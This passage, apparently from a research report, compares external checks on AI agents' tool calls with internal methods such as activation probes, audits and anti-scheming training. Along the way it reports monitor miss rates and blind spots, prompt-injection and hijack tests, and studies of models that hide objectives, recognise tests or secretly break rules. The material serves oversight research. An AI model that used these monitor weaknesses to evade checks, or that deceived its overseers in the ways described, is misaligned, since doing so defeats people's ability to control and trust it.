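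The standards could still make a difference, because a shared format lowers the cost of each additional policy engine and might lead an undecided company to buy one. Montenegro doubts that the industry will agree on a single format, because governance vendors sell control over the decision. He suggests watching whether major agent frameworks build in support for the OWASP standard within a year. If they don't, the standard will have had little chance to displace internal work.

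### The case for a separate enforcer

The idea of putting enforcement in a separate component is much older than AI agents. In 1972 a study for the US Air Force, led by James Anderson, considered how people with different security clearances could safely share a computer. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that decides whether each attempt to use a file or other resource is allowed. The monitor had to meet three conditions:

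- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system calls it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to verify completely.

The Next Web argues that an AI model fails all three conditions. It is not tamperproof, because an attacker can influence it through the text it reads. It is not verifiable, because nobody can check its billions of parameters line by line. The remaining condition is that the system never skips the check, and here The Next Web describes the model as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that somebody tricks into misusing its authority. That is a real weakness, but it does not mean that the system skips the check. The other two failures are enough to conclude that a model should not be the only thing enforcing the rules on itself.

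CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, shows how far the approach can go. In the sales example, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: get the sales figures, summarise them, look up the leadership team and send the email.
2. A second model reads any untrusted documents and extracts what the program needs. It has no access to tools.
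3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

An instruction hidden in a document could spoil the wording of the summary, but it could not add a step to the program. This protection holds even if both models are easy to fool. But it only defends against planted instructions, and it relies on the first model to write a sensible program. If that model addressed the email to the partner list on its own, the software would send it unless a policy forbade it.

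Real interception products may not meet the 1972 conditions either. Microsoft's runtime checks an action only if the host calls the runtime. A policy that depends on a language model's assessment of an email brings back a component that nobody can verify and an attacker can try to manipulate. Zenity says its product makes deterministic decisions by understanding an agent's intent. The final rule might be simple enough to verify, but the component that infers intent probably isn't. Security engineers had a similar problem after 1972, when they found it hard to keep the enforcing part of an operating system small once customers wanted more from it.

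A reference monitor also enforces only the policy it has. Anderson's version could check whether a user was allowed to read a file, but not whether reading it was a good idea. An agent's tasks involve many more judgements of the second kind. The argument concerns where to put the final check, so it leaves open how much to spend on making the model propose fewer bad actions. The Next Web calls alignment necessary, and says the outer layer makes the surrounding system accountable without making the model safe.

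### Why internal research changes direction

Internal research shifts for many reasons, and some shifts could be mistaken for displacement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, then among the most popular tools in the field. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic.

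The team tested whether these features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. Simple probes applied directly to the activations did better. The team kept working on interpretability but shifted more of its effort to other methods, and Google later built the probes it now uses in Gemini. The number of papers on sparse autoencoders might therefore fall because of this disappointing experiment, which took place more than a year before either hook standard appeared.

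Company politics matter too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is right, the group's members could still be doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

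Interpretability attracts researchers partly because its projects are well defined and give quick feedback, and because the skills are useful in well-paid machine-learning jobs. Harder alignment problems often lack these attractions. Some alignment researchers worry that interpretability draws too much talent away from those problems, which would mean one internal approach is displacing another.

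Commercial results can encourage developers to fund internal work even if interception discourages it. Goodfire reports that it used interpretability during training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. A developer might pay for that to improve its product, regardless of what its customers had done about interception hooks.

### Less pressure or more demand for signals

The strongest argument that interception displaces internal work is that it reduces the pressure on developers to fix their models. Suppose an AI sales assistant proposes to email customer data to an outsider, and a policy engine blocks it. The deployer has lost nothing and has little reason to complain. The developer may never learn that its model proposed the email, because the log belongs to the deployer. If this happened at thousands of companies, the developer would hear about fewer failures and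 have less commercial reason to fix those that remained.

Visible controls could also satisfy board members and insurers who might otherwise ask about the model itself. Like a regulator's inspector, they can confirm far more easily that a policy engine exists than that a model's training has worked.

A counterargument is that interception gives people a use for better internal signals. A policy engine can hold an email for human review when it can't classify it confidently. If it holds 200 emails a day and only ten are harmful, the deployer is paying people to read 190 harmless ones, and might pay for a probe score that helped sort them. Goodfire already sells monitors that read a model's internal states while it runs, and a company with a process for acting on warnings is a more likely customer. If the deployer shared its log of blocked emails, the developer could also use them as examples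 for training or for testing a probe.

Which effect is larger depends partly on whether those records reach the developer and whether deployers treat a blocked action as a success or as a sign that they need a better model. The message format doesn't determine either. A contract could require the deployer to report serious blocked actions to the developer, perhaps in return for a discount.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 supports the view that interception and internal work can grow together. After its models caused security breaches, OpenAI talked to Goodfire while tightening its monitoring. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* included plans to expand chain-of-thought monitoring and to advance alignment research. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work on site to evaluate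 its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two days later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described using alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring together.

This shows that more interception did not stop OpenAI from seeking more internal work, at least in a crisis. It is only weak evidence that interception encourages internal work, because the breaches gave the company a reason to do more of both. Even if the two are substitutes, both could grow if the fear of another breach was strong enough. OpenAI is also a developer that controls both kinds of work, whereas the pressure argument mostly concerns what happens when deployers stop asking for internal work.

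### A before-and-after comparison

The best place to test this would be companies that run models with public weights. Unlike most deployers, they can install hooks and also attach probes or do further safety training, so the same organisation decides on both interception and internal work. There are also enough of these companies to compare those that adopt a standard hook with those that don't.

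Suppose researchers collected the following figures, which are invented, for average annual spending on internal methods:

| Companies | Year before the standards | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted standard hooks | $100,000 | $130,000 | +$30,000 |
| Did not adopt them | $100,000 | $150,000 | +$50,000 |

Looking only at the adopters, somebody might conclude that nothing had been displaced, because their internal spending grew by 30%. But the other companies' spending grew by $50,000. If the adopters would otherwise have done the same, the estimated effect of the hooks is:

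$30,000 − $50,000 = −$20,000

Each adopter spent $20,000 less on internal work than it would have without the hooks. If the second group's spending had risen only to $110,000, the same calculation would give an increase of $20,000, suggesting that the hooks had raised demand for internal work.

The comparison works only if the two groups are similar. A company might adopt hooks because an agent had just leaked its data, and the same leak might make it spend more on probes. The comparison would then understate displacement. Researchers could check whether both groups' spending had followed the same trend for several years beforehand, and could leave out companies with recent incidents.

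They would also need to record total spending on oversight. If the adopters had a fixed total and spent the $20,000 on a policy engine, the shared budget caused the reduction in internal work, and a larger budget might fix it. If they had money left over and still chose less internal work, that would point to a negative cross effect.

Developers are harder to study because there are only a few of them, and because the summer's breaches followed the standards within weeks, so a simple comparison of 2025 with 2027 could not separate the effects of the two. If each developer published the staff and computing time it gave to interpretability, safety training and monitoring in each year from 2025, researchers could see whether internal work grew more slowly at the developers whose customers used the most hooks. Records of individual decisions would be even more useful, such as a memo rejecting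 a probe project because the developer's customers already had policy engines.

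## What interception misses and whether internal methods can use the same hooks

Recent tests show that interception catches many harmful actions but tends to miss certain kinds. These misses are the main reason not to neglect work on the model itself. Internal methods now have results too, but researchers have rarely tested both approaches on the same cases.

### How well checks on tool calls work

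Interception works best when someone can write the rules down. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) turned the policies of simulated retail, airline and telecom companies into 45 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Before each tool call, their software checks that some permission covers the call, that the call meets every requirement, and that no prohibition applies. One requirement is that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange the agent is about to make. If the check hits an error, the call doesn't run.

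In a test with five open-weight Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when the checks were off and none when they were on. With the checks on, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agents learned only that a call had not run. It fell to 70.9% when they were also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, a drop that could be due to chance.

The team also proved that the program applies the rules exactly as written. Any remaining failure must come from a bad or missing rule, false information about the environment, or an action that never reaches the check.

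But a strict policy can also block legitimate work. On a second benchmark, the policy let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks that gave the agent harmful instructions directly fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing data. The policy didn't affect legitimate work in the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.

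Few companies have a written policy that covers everything an agent might do, so many products use a language model to judge each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier, which approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of the harmless ones, which lowers that rate to 0.4%. It also clears some dangerous actions, so the share of dangerous actions the system misses rises from 6.6% to 17%.

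Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a later version of the classifier with human reviewers. Researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A company that relies on people to approve every action may have much less oversight than it thinks.

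The classifier does far worse when the user's permission is unclear. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. The classifier missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions.

| Test of the Claude Code classifier | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real use at Anthropic (52 dangerous actions, 10,000 ordinary calls) | 17% | 0.4% |
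| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not tested |
| Synthetic attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| 253 actions with ambiguous permission | 81.0% | 19.8% |

These tests used different versions of the classifier, but the miss rates probably varied mostly because some cases were harder than others, so no single rate describes a product like this. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

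A stricter guard isn't necessarily better at distinguishing adversarial conversations from ordinary ones. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two guards on conversations with several AI assistants. The lighter one blocked 5.0% to 25.0% of the changes assistants proposed in adversarial conversations and at most 5.9% of those in ordinary ones. The stricter one blocked 20.7% to 57.5% in adversarial conversations, but also 18.4% to 38.3% in ordinary ones.

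The effect on finished work is harder to measure. *Permission Denied* (2026) gave coding agents tasks under a strict security policy. On tasks that needed a new solution to comply with the policy, agents passed 66.2% of attempts with no blocked action and 46.7% of attempts with at least one blocked action. The blocks may not have caused the failures, since harder tasks probably lead to more blocks and more failures.

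The delay from interception depends on what checks each action. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that took a median of 1.72 milliseconds per action, missed 5.4% of dangerous actions and blocked 2.3% of safe ones. A language model doing the same job took 1.35 seconds per action, which would add more than two minutes to a task with 100 tool calls. In early tests reported in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine that reasons with formal rules answered in under 10 milliseconds.

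### Where these checks run out

Some harm results from a series of steps that are each permitted. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore argue that a policy should judge the whole sequence. Their policy takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. The organisation's state matters because two agents can each follow their own rules and together carry confidential information across a barrier.

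A hook can receive the session's history, so interception can catch a harmful sequence of actions if somebody has anticipated it, but unanticipated sequences are harder to catch. *StepGuard* (2026) includes a manual review of 575 mistakes by a model trained to judge actions before they run. Of these, 268 were misses, and catching some of them would have required the model to connect intentions, permissions, the effects of tools and later consequences across several steps. The other 307 were false alarms, about a quarter of which came from suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely.

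Intentions are a separate difficulty, because the same action can serve a good or bad purpose. The sales assistant might run the same query on the customer table to complete its report or to prepare a leak. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into approving something, but this also removes evidence about the agent's purpose. For this reason, Anthropic calls action blocking and chain-of-thought monitoring complementary.

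Other actions take place outside the environment that the hook covers. A tool call contains a tool's name and arguments, but the tool's code may do more than the call suggests. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) moved the check to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. A language model judges unfamiliar system calls, with the user's task and the tool call as context.

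The evaluation combined 340 attacks with ordinary coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 99.41% of the time against an unprotected agent and 10.59% against a protected one. In runs without attacks, only 0.25% of tool calls failed because of the checks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The system added 47 seconds per task.

This result weakens the case for internal methods a little. Errico had ruled out relying on a kernel monitor alone because low-level events don't show what an agent is trying to do. AgentBouncer supplies that context from outside the model, so external interception can fill some of its own gaps. But it protects only the machine it runs on, and attacks there still succeeded about one time in ten.

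A check on tool calls also doesn't stop harm in the agent's reply, such as dangerous medical advice. In the customer-service and travel tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the checks, compared with 41.0% without them. Microsoft's `output` hook could examine the reply, but this would still require a reliable way to judge it.

### What probes have achieved in production

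Anthropic uses activation probes to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes an answer. When the probe's score is high, a separate language model also reads the conversation, and the system combines their scores:

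*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

Each *z* is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and higher probabilities have positive logits.

Anthropic ran this system alongside real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design in which one language model checked everything. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

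The combination beat either part alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes. Suppose a hook and a probe each miss 10% of harmful actions. Together they miss 1% (10% × 10%) if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they always miss the same actions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely related to the language model's than two language models' scores were to each other. This is some of the best evidence that an internal method can add something to external checks, although it concerns conversations, not tool calls.

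Google's probes have had more visible failures. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 13.69% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and 99.13% of similar requests buried in very long prompts. Using the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead cut the second figure to 3.03%. But this probe still missed 42.46% of requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same text, missed 20.65%. A probe can therefore do worse than an outside reader on disguised requests, the cases that matter most to an attacker.

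Both companies built these probes to detect what users ask for. There is less evidence on whether probes can detect an agent's own intentions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained a probe on a Llama model and set it to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. At that setting, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests, but they concluded that it was not yet a robust defence.

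### What audits and training have achieved

Auditors can take more time than a probe does and combine several methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only exchange text with the model, and it failed. This suggests access matters, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also searched the training data.

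Anthropic then used interpretability on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, and found internal representations connected with recognising a test. When researchers suppressed these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Without the suppression, logs of tool calls would have shown only the good behaviour.

Training has produced some of the largest measured reductions in bad behaviour. Training on Anthropic's examples with reasons cut the rate from 22% to about 3%. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to reason about written principles against deception before it acted. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs, but some serious failures remained. The model also recognised tests more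 often after training, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

A test of planted instructions provides rare evidence about both training and interception in the same product. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models in Claude Code. None succeeded with the classifier and its companion probe switched on, according to Anthropic. But without those safeguards, the success rate averaged only 0.09%, so they had little left to stop. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made the newer ones look safer. The same attacks still succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. A deployer that compared only the two companies' hooks would miss most of the difference in risk.

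### A probe's score in a standard hook

Internal methods don't need a separate channel to reach a policy engine. The `annotations` field in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification already accepts evidence from outside services. Suppose the sales assistant runs on a closed model whose developer has trained a probe to detect when the model is following instructions in a document instead of the user's. With invented numbers, a check might run like this:

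1. The model requests an email to an outside partner. The developer's server runs the probe on the activations behind this response, gets a score of 0.90, and stores it under the response's ID.
2. The host reaches the `pre_tool_call` hook and sends the runtime a snapshot with the proposed email and the ID.
3. The manifest lists the developer's web service as an annotator. The runtime sends it the ID and receives the score.
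4. A second annotator reads only the text of the email, finds little wrong with it and returns 0.30.
5. The runtime places both scores in `annotations` and calls the policy engine.
6. The policy engine combines the scores, checks the recipient and returns a verdict.

The policy could borrow Anthropic's formula. A score of 0.90 has a logit of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and a score of 0.30 has a logit of −0.85. The combined logit is:

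0.55 × 2.20 + 0.45 × (−0.85) = 0.83

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.70. If the policy escalates any outside email that scores above 0.5, a person will review this one. Suppose the assistant proposes the same email in a session where the user did ask for it, and the probe returns 0.05. The combined score falls to about 0.12 and the email goes out. The two emails are identical, so a policy based only on their text and recipient would have treated them the same.

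Anthropic chose its weights for its own probe and classifier, so a deployer would need to find its own by testing. Some rules should also apply regardless of the score. For example, the policy could still deny every outside email once the session has accessed personal data.

A deployer can use the score to add checks or to remove them. In the earlier example, a company held 200 emails a day for review, of which ten were harmful. Suppose the probe flags eight of the ten and also 19 of the 190 harmless ones. If staff read only the flagged emails, they read 27 a day instead of 200, but two harmful emails go out. If they still read all 200 and use the score only to hold additional emails, a wrong score can waste staff time but can't let out an email that would otherwise have been held. A cautious company would probably start that way, though most of the time savings come from the riskier approach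 of reading only flagged emails.

A score has no effect until something acts on it, and the hook can stop the email, so the cross effect is positive here.

### Why deployers don't receive such scores

The example depends on the developer sharing the score. Closed models usually return text and tool requests, with no standard place for a probe's result. Attackers could also use the score to find inputs that the probe misses. The developer could make this harder by returning only "flagged" or "not flagged", or by limiting the service to vetted customers.

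Claude Code works even though its two safeguards share no information. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, the system adds a warning to the text that the agent reads. A separate classifier approves the agent's actions. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it never receives the warning. Anthropic keeps outside text away from the classifier because that text could manipulate it. The two safeguards could probably share a single number, which would carry much less risk.

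A score is hard to check when the model's reasoning is hidden. The person reviewing the email may receive the score of 0.90 and a summary of the reasoning, but not the full text that could explain the score. Many probes compute a score for each token, so the developer could partly address this by pointing to the passage in the deployer's own document where the score rose, without revealing any activations or reasoning.

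Scores from different models are also hard to compare. Two developers' probes might both return 0.80, but with a threshold of 0.80, the first might flag one harmless email in 1,000 and the second one in 20. With 190 harmless emails a day, the first would cause a false alarm about every five days and the second nine or ten a day. Developers can also have different priorities when they set thresholds. Google counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when it chose its thresholds, and a bank might prefer the opposite.

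A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe. Besides the probe's score, a useful standard field would therefore need to identify the property, the model and the version of the probe, and give the rates of misses and false alarms on a named set of tests. A single miss rate would not be enough, since in Google's results the same probe missed 3% of long requests and 42% of disguised ones.

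Finally, the deployer has to trust the developer. A developer could skip the probe to save money or choose a threshold that made its model look safe. The deployer could plant harmless instructions in its own documents and check that the score goes up. This would expose a probe that was missing or broken, but not one that caught obvious instructions and missed subtler ones.

### What hardware can prove

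Some processors can load software into a protected part of memory, compute a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes), and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can then check what software was running.

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, uses this to create records of what agents do. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the specification's page on the main site for Python software, shows a sample record for an agent that processes payments. It contains:

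- the model's name and a hash of its weights
- the type of processor and a hash of the software environment
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system was enforcing it
- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the list of tool calls, and their number

With such a record, a company could show an auditor that a particular policy was in force when its agent made a payment. The company couldn't edit the list of tool calls afterwards without being detected, because the edited list would have a different hash. Ordinary logs are weaker evidence because the people under investigation often control them.

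The record cannot show whether the policy was good or why the model proposed the payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, who accepts that people may not always be able to predict how agents reason and offers proof of what the agents did. The sample record has no field for activations or a probe's score. The Internet-Draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) has a similar scope. It proposes a format for records of agents' conversations, with evidence of how the conversations were recorded.

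A chip can also attest only to what it runs. If the agent's software is on the deployer's computer and the model is on the developer's, the deployer's chip cannot compute a hash of the weights. The developer would have to supply a signed record from its own hardware.

That arrangement could make a probe's score more trustworthy. If the developer ran the probe in protected memory, a signed hash could show that the score of 0.90 came from the same probe an auditor had tested. The deployer would not have to take the developer's word that the probe had run, but would still need the auditor's tests to interpret the score.

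### Training leaves nothing to intercept

A probe produces a new result each time the model runs, which a hook can transmit. Training-time alignment produces no such result. When it succeeds, the log shows only an ordinary session, and a badly trained model could leave the same log if nothing in that session prompted it to misbehave.

A standard could instead cover evidence about the model as a whole. An audit report might have fields for:

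- the version of the model and a hash of its weights
- the behaviours the auditors tested, with the number of trials and failures
- whether the developer had trained the model on similar tests
- how often the model appeared to recognise a test
- what access the auditors had to the weights, activations, reasoning and training data

The field about similar tests matters because Anthropic found that training a model on scenarios close to a test can improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

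This evidence could still reach a policy engine once per session. At Microsoft's `agent_startup` hook, a policy could compare the hash of the model's weights with a list of audited models and block the agent from starting if the model wasn't listed. If the developer's hardware had signed the hash, it would connect the report to the model that was running.

An audit with a limited number of trials can't rule out rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, auditors could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. An agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day could still misbehave up to ten times a day. If a hook missed 17% of those actions, fewer than two a day would get through. Together, the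 audit and the hook provide much stronger assurance than either alone, provided that the model behaves as it did in the tests and that its rare failures aren't the ones the hook tends to miss.

### Tools and proposals for access to model internals

Researchers who study open-weight models already have something like interception hooks inside the model. PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks, lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, to any layer. The hook runs whenever the layer does and can read or change its activations. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, gives the internal parts of many models common names, so researchers can reuse much of their code across those models.

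Even if a standard for internal access gave activations the same names in every model, a number at layer 20 of one model would have no particular relation to the number in the same place in another. The standard could make experiments easier to move between models, but researchers would still have to train and test a new probe for each one.

Running large models also takes more computing power than most universities have. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, hosts open-weight models for researchers. A researcher uses a library called NNsight to write a short program that reads or changes a model's activations, and the service runs it and returns the results. A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model without releasing the weights.

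Proposals to give outsiders more access to models are several years old. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what outside researchers need and suggested special interfaces for them. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors should be able to examine a model's internals and the records of how its developer built it. It also described safeguards against leaks, such as having auditors work at the developer's offices. OpenAI's embedded assessments, which bring Goodfire and three other groups on site, are similar, but OpenAI chose the groups and could end the arrangement.

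Deployers could need much less access than auditors. A developer might let a bank upload its own probe, then run it on the model's activations and return only the score. A simple linear probe would take almost no compute, but it could leak more than the developer intended, because each score is a weighted sum of the activations. If a model has 4,000 activations at some layer, a customer who ran 4,000 different probes on the same text could solve the equations and recover every activation. The developer would have to limit the number of probes per customer, round the scores, or return only yes or no.
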